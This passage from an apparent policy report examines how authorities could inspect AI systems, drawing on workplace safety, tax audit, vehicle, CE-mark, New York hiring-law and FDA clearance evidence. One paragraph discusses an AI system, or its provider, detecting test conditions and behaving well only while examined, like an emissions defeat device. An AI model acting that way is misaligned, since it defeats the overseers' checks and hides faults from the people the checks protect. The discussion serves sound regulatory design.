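The sampling formula treats each check as an independent draw. A random draw from a complete list meets this condition even if many systems share a model, because chance alone decides which ones the inspector sees. But registers of AI systems are incomplete, and inspectors who work through a few large providers will keep meeting the same models. A standard correction is:

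effective checks = checks ÷ (1 + (checks per model − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if two systems that share a model are no more likely to both be faulty than any other two, and 1 if all the systems on a model are sound or faulty together. If inspectors check ten systems on each of 30 models and the correlation is 0.5, their 300 checks give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Finding no faults would then rule out only fault rates above about 5.5%, whereas 300 independent checks would rule out rates above about 1%. If all 300 systems were copies of one scan reader with identical software and settings, the checks would amount to a single check of its design. Results can also go out of date suddenly, because one update to a shared model can introduce a fault into thousands of systems that passed the month before.

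A larger sample cannot help if a system behaves well only while someone is examining it. Some carmakers have sold vehicles with defeat devices, which make emission controls work less well on the road than in the official test. An AI provider could do something similar on purpose, or a model might respond to cues that distinguish a test from ordinary use without its provider intending this. If the fault never appears during an examination, no number of checks will find it. If it appears in one examination in 20, the penalty in the earlier example would have to be 4,000 times the gain to deter cheating. Inspectors would do better to study records of real use, or to test a system through an ordinary customer's account, than to repeat the same test on more copies.

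Shared software can make deterrence easier, however. If a provider has sold 1,000 copies of a faulty system in a market of 100,000 systems, 500 random inspections a year have a 99% chance of reaching at least one copy. A provider that had sold only one copy would face a 1 in 200 chance. But the provider of 1,000 copies also gains from cheating on all of them, so the penalty needs to reflect every copy sold. A fine based only on the copy inspected would deter very little.

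Becker's theory also assumes that a firm knows it is cheating, but an AI provider may not know that its system is faulty. Its gain is then the money it saved by not testing. A penalty for the fault can still encourage testing, but a provider that would struggle to find the fault even with careful tests has less reason to test. If the law penalises knowing about a fault more heavily than failing to test for it, the provider may prefer not to test.

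Finally, Harrington's basic model assumes that inspections are always accurate. Tests of AI systems will sometimes raise false alarms, for instance when an unusual set of prompts produces a bad answer that ordinary users would never see. A system with two groups can cope with such errors, because a firm wrongly moved to the closely watched group can return to the other group by complying. Some economists have proposed a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that with false alarms every firm would eventually end up in this third group, and the authority would be back to inspecting everyone.

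## Which systems should be inspected first?

Harrington's scheme sorts firms by their record with inspectors, but most AI providers have no such record yet, so a new authority has to choose its first targets some other way. It might want to find the most violations, prevent the most harm, learn how common faults are, or treat firms evenly, and these aims often favor different targets.

Suppose one hiring tool has a 20% chance of being unlawfully biased and screens 500 applicants a year, while another has a 5% chance and screens 50,000. An inspector who wants to find violations should start with the first tool. An inspector who wants to prevent harm should start with the second, because checking it would spare an average of 2,500 applicants a year from a biased tool, compared with 100 for the first. Someone who wants to know how common biased tools are would pick tools at random.

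Treating firms evenly can mean giving every firm the same chance of a visit, or giving the same chance only to firms of similar risk. A lottery within each risk tier meets the second, weaker standard and also makes it harder for an inspector to skip a friend's firm.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), pursues several of these aims at once. Its policy is to select enough tax returns from every class to assure "all taxpayers of equitable consideration", to use statistics on likely errors and to use auditors efficiently, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. These aims conflicted when the IRS piloted an AI model for choosing individual returns. The model was expected to bring in more tax per hour of audit work, but also to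 lead to more audits that left the tax bill unchanged, which burden people who have paid correctly. At the time of the report, managers had not decided whether to deploy it.

An agency that counts proven violations will also tend to pick easy cases. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, says this draws the IRS towards low-income people who claim a tax credit for workers, because computers can easily spot their errors. Auditing ten people with incomes above $10 million might find nothing wrong in nine cases and recover $500,000 in the tenth, which is a poor success rate but a good return. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) concluded that the IRS could do more for equity when choosing which claims for such credits to audit.

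### Going where a visit prevents the most harm

The best evidence on preventing harm comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which can visit less than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces that it and its state partners oversee. From 1999 to 2014 it ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting. Each year it listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates in its survey of hazardous industries, and made a second list of about 7,000 with the next-highest rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could visit into software, which picked that many at random. The other workplaces had similar injury records, so researchers could use them as a control group.

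Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the two groups on the lists for 2001 to 2010. On average, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.4, or 9%, over the next five years. They valued the reduction at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

The 9% estimate depends on an adjustment for which workplaces were actually inspected. Without it, Johnson and colleagues found about 3.5% fewer serious injuries at the workplaces the software had picked than at the others. The adjustment matters because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the picked workplaces, and within four years they had visited more than a quarter of the others. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports a weaker result from the analysis the researchers had specified in advance: a 4%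 reduction at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 injuries each, over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures therefore calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The 4% figure is probably too low, because it doesn't account for later visits to the control group.

An earlier trial in California supports the larger estimate. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections cut injury rates by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review.

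Johnson and colleagues then estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections at different workplaces. Their best rule would have averted up to about twice as many injuries, worth up to $850 million over the decade. Conversable Economist quotes the results for each rule:

| Which workplaces OSHA visits | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rates two years earlier (the actual programme) | 1.0 times |
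| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted | 2.1 times |
| Largest reduction predicted | 2.2 times |

Inspectors can first visit the workplaces where the most people are predicted to get hurt if nobody visits, or those where a visit is predicted to prevent the most injuries. Suppose a foundry is likely to have 30 serious injuries over five years, and a visit would prevent one of them because the managers already take the usual precautions. A warehouse is likely to have 15, and a visit would prevent four because nobody there has trained the forklift drivers. An inspector who goes by predicted injuries would visit the foundry, even though a visit to the warehouse would prevent three more injuries.

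Reductions are harder to predict because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without a visit. Johnson and colleagues used a causal forest, a method that groups workplaces with similar features and compares injuries at those selected by lottery with injuries at the rest. Without the lottery, inspected workplaces might have differed from the others in ways the data did not show, and the comparison would have been much less reliable.

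Counting injuries over four years delivers three-quarters of the improvement that the best rule offers. Conversable Economist explains that injuries vary from year to year, so a workplace can top a one-year list through bad luck and then improve without help. A four-year count is also easier to explain to a firm that asks why it was chosen. Part of the gain may come from choosing larger workplaces, where one visit protects more people. OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate, while the researchers predicted the number of injuries. An authority could probably get much of the same benefit by ranking AI systems on complaints over several years and the number of people affected, if its register recorded that number.

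These gains are simulated, and OSHA did not try the rules in practice. The gains held up in one demanding test, in which the researchers trained their models on the lists for 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the lists for 2007 to 2010.

All these rules also rely on what employers report. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many compliant firms and misses dangerous ones that report inaccurately or have not yet had a serious accident. OSHA tried to counter this by adding some workplaces to its lists because they had reported very few injuries or had not answered the survey. An AI authority that ranks systems by reported incidents would need a similar check on providers that report none.

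The programme seems to have worked through the inspections themselves rather than the threat of them. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's main list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Yet among uninspected workplaces, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between the two sides of the cutoff. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so managers may not have known that an inspection was more likely.

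### How good is an inspector's own judgement?

Inspectors also know things that no survey records. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured the value of that knowledge. Working with the state's pollution regulator, researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. Inspectors could not choose which plants got the extra visits, but they kept their discretion over the ordinary ones.

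An authority that judged the extra inspections by visits and citations would have called them a success, but they did not significantly reduce average emissions. In an early version of the research, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be visited and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly.

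*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes the weak effect to poor targeting. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers used a model fitted to the trial's data to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

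This is strong evidence against replacing experienced inspectors' choices with a lottery, but weaker support for trusting the first choices of a new AI authority, whose staff have no past visits to draw on. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information on how much plants polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Discretion can also let officials pursue their own interests, which is one reason to record why an inspector chose a firm.

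### Why targeting needs some random checks

Targeting has a weakness that grows with use. Inspectors who visit only the places with high risk scores never collect evidence that the low scores are wrong. Suppose an authority can make 500 inspections a year in a market of 100,000 AI systems, and its inspectors recognise every fault:

| Risk tier | Systems | Share faulty | Faulty systems |
|---|---|---|---|
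| High | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| Low | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.55% | 1,550 |

If all 500 inspections go to the high tier, inspectors will find about 100 faults, compared with about 8 if they choose the 500 systems at random from the whole market. But targeting only the high tier leaves the two lower tiers uninspected, and they contain 1,350 of the 1,550 faulty systems (87%).

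The authority does not know these fault rates when it starts. If the true rate in the low tier were 10%, that tier would hold 9,000 faulty systems instead of 900. But if the authority inspected only the high tier for a year, its records would show 500 inspections and about 100 faults in either case. Software trained on those records would have no examples of faults in the lower tiers, so it would probably keep sending inspectors to the high tier, and more inspections there would not correct this.

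Suppose the authority instead makes 400 inspections in the high tier and 50 in each of the others, choosing at random within each tier. It will find about 80 faults in the high tier, two or three in the middle tier and perhaps one in the low tier. The total is about 83, or 17 fewer than if it made all 500 inspections in the high tier. That difference slightly understates the loss, because the authority misses 20 faults in the most dangerous tier and gains about three that are likely to do less harm.

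The 50 checks of low-tier systems can warn the authority if faults are common there. If 1% of these systems are faulty, the checks have only about a 1% chance of finding three or more faults. If 10% are faulty, the chance is 89%. Finding three faults would be a good reason to move some kinds of system to a higher tier. Finding none would rule out rates above about 6%, by the rule of three, but would not confirm that the rate is 1%.

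The split also allows an estimate for the whole market, provided the authority weights each fault by the number of systems that each inspection represents. In the high tier, each inspection stands for 2.5 systems (1,000 ÷ 400). In the middle tier it stands for 180, and in the low tier for 1,800:

estimated faulty systems = 2.5 × faults found in high tier + 180 × faults found in middle tier + 1,800 × faults found in low tier

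On average this gives the right answer, 1,550. In any one year it can be far off, because a single fault in the low tier adds 1,800 to the total. Other splits do better at measuring the market and much worse at finding faults:

| Inspections (high / middle / low) | Faults found | Typical error in the estimated total of 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 / 0 / 0 | 100 | No estimate possible |
| 400 / 50 / 50 | 83 | About 1,300 |
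| 5 / 45 / 450 (about what a uniform draw gives) | 8 | About 550 |
| 18 / 87 / 395 (the best split for measuring) | 12 | About 500 |

The best split for measuring the market is almost the reverse of the best split for finding faults. An authority that chooses 400/50/50 should use its 100 lower-tier checks to look for serious mistakes in its tiers. It could pool five years of results to cut the typical error to about 580, but providers may have changed most of the systems by then.

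The low-tier checks also do little to deter violations, because under this split a low-tier provider has a 1 in 1,800 chance of inspection each year, compared with 40% for a high-tier provider. For the low tier, the authority would have to rely on complaints, large penalties or cheaper checks that it can run on many systems at once.

### What tax audits show about mixing the two

The IRS already runs both targeted and random audits. Its ordinary audits target returns that look likely to understate the tax due. It also audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It uses the results of these random audits to train one of its main risk models.

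Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the research audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated an agency that could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns each year. Their mixed design groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws at random from each group, giving returns in riskier groups a higher chance of selection. It weights the results by each return's chance of selection, as in the example above.

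| How the agency picks 600 returns a year | Extra tax found, 2006–2014 | Average bias in the estimate of underpayment | Typical variation in the estimate | Audits that change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Mixed design | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

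The mixed design found about 5% less tax than pure targeting, a difference that could be due to chance, and almost eliminated the bias. However, its estimates varied much more from one simulation to the next, so an agency using it could be badly wrong in a given year even though it would be right on average. A more cautious version reduced the variation to 24.5% and still found $40.5 million.

Picking just 10% of returns at random and using a predictive model to estimate underpayment across the whole population was simpler, and it also cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. This estimate varied less than the mixed design's, but Henderson and colleagues consider the remaining bias unacceptable for many public purposes. A small bias may matter less to an AI authority that mainly wants to know whether its risk tiers are badly wrong.

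The simulation probably overstates how well targeting works, because every method began with two years of random audits, so even the purely targeted agency started with good data. A new authority that targeted from the first day would have only its own guesses to learn from. It therefore has reason to choose a larger share of its inspections at random in the first years. It could reduce that share as evidence builds up and raise it again when the market changes.

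Random audits burden the people who receive them, and critics of the IRS's research audits object to imposing this on people who have paid what they owe. More than half of the random audits in the simulation changed nothing. The number of research audits was already falling by 2022, and the IRS was under pressure to cut it further.

Random selection also doesn't help auditors find more of the problems in the cases they examine. The IRS assumes that even its research audits miss a great deal, and correcting for this statistically raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). GAO found that the IRS had not analysed why its auditors miss so much. An AI authority would need to recheck some of its own random inspections to find what its inspectors missed.

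### Regulators that use AI to choose targets

Several regulators now use AI to decide where to look. Financial regulators use it to monitor firms' exposures and communications (Davis 2026, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*). The FDA has begun using AI in its inspection work, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*. In June 2025 the IRS had 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud detection, 18 of them in operation, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The software typically gives a return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead.

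Little evidence shows that these tools choose better than the methods they replaced. TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for comparing them once they were in use, though it had tested some beforehand. The clearest reported benefit is saved staff time. A model that took over sorting individual returns freed 14 employees to do audits, which managers estimated could add $26.1 million a year in tax assessments. That estimate reflects the extra audits and doesn't show that the model picks better returns. The IRS had no specific results for a model that flags unusual corporate returns. Another model had helped select 82 large partnerships for audit by April 2024, but those audits were not finished.

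The models the inspector general reviewed flag unusual patterns in current tax returns and do not learn from past audits. This avoids one source of bias, since they don't repeat auditors' old choices. But an unusual return may be lawful, and a common form of cheating may not look unusual. The inspector general recommended feeding audit results back into the models. For an AI authority, this would help most if some of the results came from random inspections.

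The IRS has lost many of its auditors. Its chief executive told lawmakers in 2026 that technology was helping to target audits more efficiently, but partnership audits fell 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that revenue from audits dropped from roughly $10 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in 2025. We can't tell from these totals whether the remaining audits were better chosen, but any improvement was too small to make up for the lost revenue.

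Fewer audits could also weaken the software. IRS officials told GAO that the agency may no longer collect enough audit results to train new models reliably, or to retrain existing ones when a new tax law changes how people behave. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns because the agency may no longer have the staff to audit the returns the model selects.

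## What is missed when makers certify their own products?

Inspections require staff even when they are well chosen, so most authorities also rely heavily on makers to certify their own products. Authorities can still test products once they are on sale. How much they miss depends on how often they test and whether their staff could repeat the maker's test.

### How carmakers certify cars in the United States

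The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for brakes, seat belts, headlamps and other parts, but it does not approve cars before sale. Canis (2021) explains in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a report to Congress, that the maker tests its own vehicles and fixes a permanent label inside the driver's door frame to certify that the car meets the standards. If the label is wrong, the maker is liable for recalls and penalties.

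After a model goes on sale, NHTSA buys a few vehicles from ordinary dealers, so that it tests what a customer would get. It also collects equipment such as child seats from factories, warehouses and shops. Independent laboratories test these samples under contract, following step-by-step procedures with check sheets. Makers can read the same procedures, and NHTSA advises them to test more strictly than the procedures require, to leave a margin of safety.

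Several steps come between a failed test and a recall order. The maker can examine the failed vehicle, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. NHTSA's engineers then analyse the data, and the agency may open an investigation and tell the maker that a recall is warranted. If the maker still refuses to recall the vehicle, the case goes to the agency's lawyers and then to a public hearing. The head of the agency can make a final decision that the vehicle breaks the rules only after that hearing, and NHTSA can then order a recall.

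In the year to March 2025, laboratories carried out 118 new vehicle tests and 373 equipment tests, according to NHTSA's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*. Equipment tests fell from 217 in one quarter to 17 two quarters later. The table does not count failures, so it gives no failure rate.

All cars of one model share a design, so it is fairer to compare the 118 tests with the number of pairings of a model and a standard than with the millions of cars sold each year. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1986) counted about 400 combinations of make and model among passenger cars, and 36 standards for vehicles. That makes up to 14,400 pairings, though some standards apply only to other kinds of vehicle. In a market of that size, 118 tests would cover about one pairing in 120.

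So few tests also can't show how well makers comply with any one standard. If NHTSA spread 118 tests evenly over 20 standards, each would get about six. Six passes would rule out only failure rates above about 39%. The programme therefore has to work mainly by deterrence, and NHTSA describes it as a strong incentive for makers to control quality.

### What auditors found at the vehicle regulator

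The threat of testing deters makers less if they can guess what won't be tested. In 1986 NHTSA had 49 standards. It could check 10 by eye, but the other 39 required testing, and it tested about 23 standards a year. GAO found that 10 of the 39 had gone untested for years and that NHTSA had never tested another three.

These were not obviously the safest standards to skip. When last tested, eight of the 13 had higher failure rates than 18 of the 29 that NHTSA selected between 1980 and 1984. Officials said they chose some standards partly to keep in business the few laboratories that could test them. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, replied that deterrence did not require testing every standard and every model each year. That is correct, but NHTSA could have chosen some standards at random, so that any of the 39 could have been tested in a given year without adding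 any tests.

Penalties were also slow and rare. GAO reviewed 223 closed investigations into vehicles or equipment that seemed to break the standards, 97 of which took between 18 months and seven years. Staff referred 47 cases to the agency's lawyers for a possible penalty, and the lawyers imposed penalties in 14 of them. About 6% of the investigations therefore ended in a fine, though makers may have worried more about the cost of a recall.

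In November 2021, another audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found weaknesses in what happened after a test. NHTSA had no documented procedure or training for reviewing the laboratories' reports, and it had not put guidance for its compliance investigations into practice. It also had no standard way to review importers' paperwork showing that they had modified foreign vehicles to meet American rules. The audit's summary gives no count of unsafe vehicles that got through as a result.

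NHTSA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations and has shown some activity since. It reviewed about 179,000 importers' packages within 30 days over four recent quarters, but that figure measures speed, not whether reviewers noticed problems. In November 2025 NHTSA proposed collecting information on vehicle model years and child seats to support its compliance work, which could give it a better sampling frame. Two months later it asked for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose, as Inside Global Tech (2026) reports. If those standards really are obsolete, dropping them would let the agency concentrate its tests on the rest.

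### How the CE mark works

The EU lets makers of many goods, including most electrical products, certify their own products through a procedure called internal control. The maker assesses the risks, tests the design or pays a laboratory to do so, and compiles a technical file with the design, the standards it applied and the test results. It must also make sure that the factory builds what the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. It normally has to keep the file for ten years and show it to a market surveillance authority on request, but no authority reads the file before sale. The CE mark on these goods is therefore the maker's own statement, although shoppers may mistake it for official approval. The AI Act lets providers use a version of this procedure for most of the sensitive uses it lists.

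One test campaign gives an idea of what self-certification can miss. In December 2023 the European Chemicals Agency reported that inspectors in 26 countries had checked more than 2,400 products, mostly consumer goods, and found more than 400 that broke EU limits on hazardous chemicals. Among electrical devices such as chargers and headphones, 52% failed, often because of lead in the solder. The inspectors chose what to check rather than sampling the market at random. Inspectors tend to look where they expect problems, so the failure rate among all electrical devices on sale was probably lower.

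The result still suggests that a clear test is not enough. A laboratory can measure lead precisely, and an inspector can buy a charger in any shop. But buyers can't see lead in the solder, so they have no reason to complain, and a small seller may close before an authority acts against it. American carmakers are few, large and easy to find, so they have more to lose from a false label. AI providers include both large, easily found firms and small ones that may soon close.

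### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, is a partial form of self-certification. The employer must hire an independent auditor, but it decides whether the law applies to its tool and posts the audit results on its own website. No authority checks the results before the employer uses the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

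impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. In federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 often prompts a closer look. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might be sued under other laws.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University students, so the findings apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in shops or warehouses.

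The data do not show that 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives its score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample, so the tool is covered. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and work sample 35% each, so the tool isn't covered there, though an applicant to both employers would see no difference.

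An employer with no audit on its website may use no tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it has hidden or posted where nobody can find it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider can confirm compliance but not noncompliance.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool, which nobody outside the companies knows. If 10% did, the 14 posted audits would mean a compliance rate of about 50%. If half did, the rate would be about 10%, and if all did, about 5%. These figures assume that every employer that posted an audit was required to, but one posted a report with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

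The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found other employers that had avoided the tools because of the law, so some of the silence may reflect a change in behaviour.

Estimates of bias based only on the published audits are probably too low. Of the 386 impact ratios in those audits, only nine were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had removed a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began searching. An employer has a clear motive to withhold a bad audit,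 since the city can fine it at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case could cost far more. This doesn't prove that employers hide bad results.

The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 tested the city's checks on employers that had posted something. As described earlier, the city found one problem among 32 companies, where the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. All of these employers had made some visible effort to comply, so the findings don't cover employers that had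 posted nothing.

DLA Piper reports that the city's reviewers had not used their own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Complaints were a poor safeguard, since 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the responsible department. A staff member told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the way it had looked was unlikely to find any. Its then commissioner had told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violators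 that don't rely on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had flagged.

The department may be more active now. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the department has a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decisions are among the department's early priorities. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, and demanding hiring records from a random sample of silent employers would show how many use a covered tool. Searching their websites cannot show this. *Null Compliance* reported in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller's auditors concluded that it could and rarely did.

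### When is a maker's word enough?

Self-certification lets makers sell products without waiting for approval. NHTSA missed its 120-day deadline on seven in eight petitions to change or add a safety standard between 2016 and 2020, so it would probably struggle to approve every new model before sale. Self-certification also costs the public little, because makers pay for the original tests. And it keeps responsibility clear, because a carmaker whose brakes fail can't say the government approved them.

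American cars have become much safer under this system. Canis cites a NHTSA estimate that technologies associated with the federal standards saved about 613,500 lives between 1960 and 2012. But this is evidence for the standards rather than for self-certification, and prior approval might have saved as many lives or more.

The system also depends on conditions that many AI products lack. The first is an objective test. American law requires vehicle standards to provide objective criteria, so an outside laboratory can repeat a carmaker's test. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to a hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also leave out some past data if they disclose this. Two competent auditors could therefore calculate different ratios for the same tool,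 and some of the disagreement between the city and the state auditors may come from loose rules rather than careless reviewers.

Writing better tests takes time. Mondaq's *Driving into 2026* lists standards for gear-shift controls, windscreen defrosting, wipers and lamps among those NHTSA wants to amend as it adapts its rules to automated vehicles. A single new standard can take years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA’s Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. An AI provider may replace its model several times in that time, so a standard that sets the result a system must achieve will probably last longer than one that describes how the system should work.

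Inspectors must also be able to get an ordinary sample. For many AI systems, opening a customer account costs an authority less than buying a car. But a provider can change the system the next day, or recognise the inspector's account and give it a better version. A hiring tool's results also depend on each employer's settings, which the authority can't buy.

The threat of a recall has to be credible. Software has an advantage here because a provider can often correct every copy with one update, whereas carmakers repaired only about 67% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2014. But an update doesn't help people the faulty version has already harmed, such as applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejected last year.

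Lawsuits can address faults that inspectors never see, but only if people know that an AI system affected them. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes some newer state laws that address this. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions and has required employers to tell employees about its use, although the detailed rules are delayed. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants the trade name and purpose of any AI tool whose output is a substantial factor in the decision. Connecticut will not require bias audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a claim. That gives employers a reason to test, whereas New York City requires them to publish their audits, and a bad audit mainly helps the people suing them.

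Some common types of AI system come much closer to these conditions than others:

| AI system | Objective test | Sample an inspector can buy | Effective recall | Lawsuits likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription app | Yes, errors on a fixed set of recordings | Yes | Yes, by update | No, most losses are small |
| Hospital scan reader | Mostly, against confirmed diagnoses | Yes, but results vary with scanners and patients | Yes, by update | Sometimes, if the patient learns of the error |
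| Hiring tool sold to employers | Partly, since ratios depend on the data used | The software, but not each employer's settings | For future applicants only | Only if applicants know about the tool |
| General-purpose chatbot | For some narrow tasks | Yes, but answers vary with instructions | Yes, by update | Sometimes, after serious harm |
| Hiring tool that an employer builds for itself | Partly | No | For future applicants only | Only if applicants know about the tool |

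The transcription app suits self-certification because an inspector could check the maker's claim in an afternoon and a mistake usually does little harm. The scan reader meets most of the conditions too, but its errors can kill, and a patient may not discover a missed tumour until treatment is no longer possible. Recalling such a product later is a poor substitute for finding the fault before sale.

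The employer's own hiring tool meets hardly any of the conditions. An inspector can't buy it, and rejected applicants may never learn that it exists. To check the employer's claims, the authority would have to demand the employer's records, and it would first need a way to choose which employers to ask.

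## What is missed when a device is cleared because it resembles an older one?

A recall comes too late for a patient whose tumour a scan-reading device has already missed, so American law requires a review of many medical devices before sale. Most go through 510(k) clearance, which compares the device with an older one, called its predicate. Far fewer go through premarket approval (PMA), which judges the device in its own right. In fiscal 2013 the FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), an industry lawyer's defence of the system.

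Clearance relies on the older device being sound. It also allows a long series of small changes without requiring anyone to test any of them on patients.

### How clearance works

A maker first works out its device's risk class. Most Class I devices and some Class II devices need no review before sale, and the other Class II devices usually go through 510(k). A new device goes into Class III by default, so a maker that can't point to a similar device may face premarket approval. If the new device is of low or moderate risk, the maker may be able to use the De Novo route instead.

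The maker then chooses a predicate, which can be a device that was on sale before the current law took effect in May 1976 or one that has itself been cleared. A maker can even cite a device that another company has voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found that it broke the law.

FDA reviewers compare the two devices by asking a series of questions, which FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out:

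1. Do the devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device fails. A different disease or group of patients does not always count as a new use.
2. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, the new device is substantially equivalent.
3. If the characteristics differ, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the device fails.
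4. If the questions are the same, do suitable tests show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one?

Shapiro gives the example of a knee implant with a new coating. Reviewers would ask whether the coating harms tissue and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone, the same questions they would ask about any coated knee implant. The implant can therefore stay on the 510(k) route, but its maker must supply test results for the coating.

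The law lets the FDA request only the minimum information it needs to decide whether two devices are equivalent. A description is often enough for features that match, and laboratory tests usually cover those that differ. Clinical studies are uncommon. The public summary for a Biomet hip system (FDA, 2004) has "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing. Shapiro says applications today can run to thousands of pages, so the Biomet file is probably a poor guide to current practice.

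### How small differences add up

Once the FDA has cleared a device, other makers can cite it as a predicate, and chains of comparisons build up over decades. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced these chains for surgical mesh, a material that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. They started with the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Nearly all the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when makers did not yet have to prove that a device was safe and effective.

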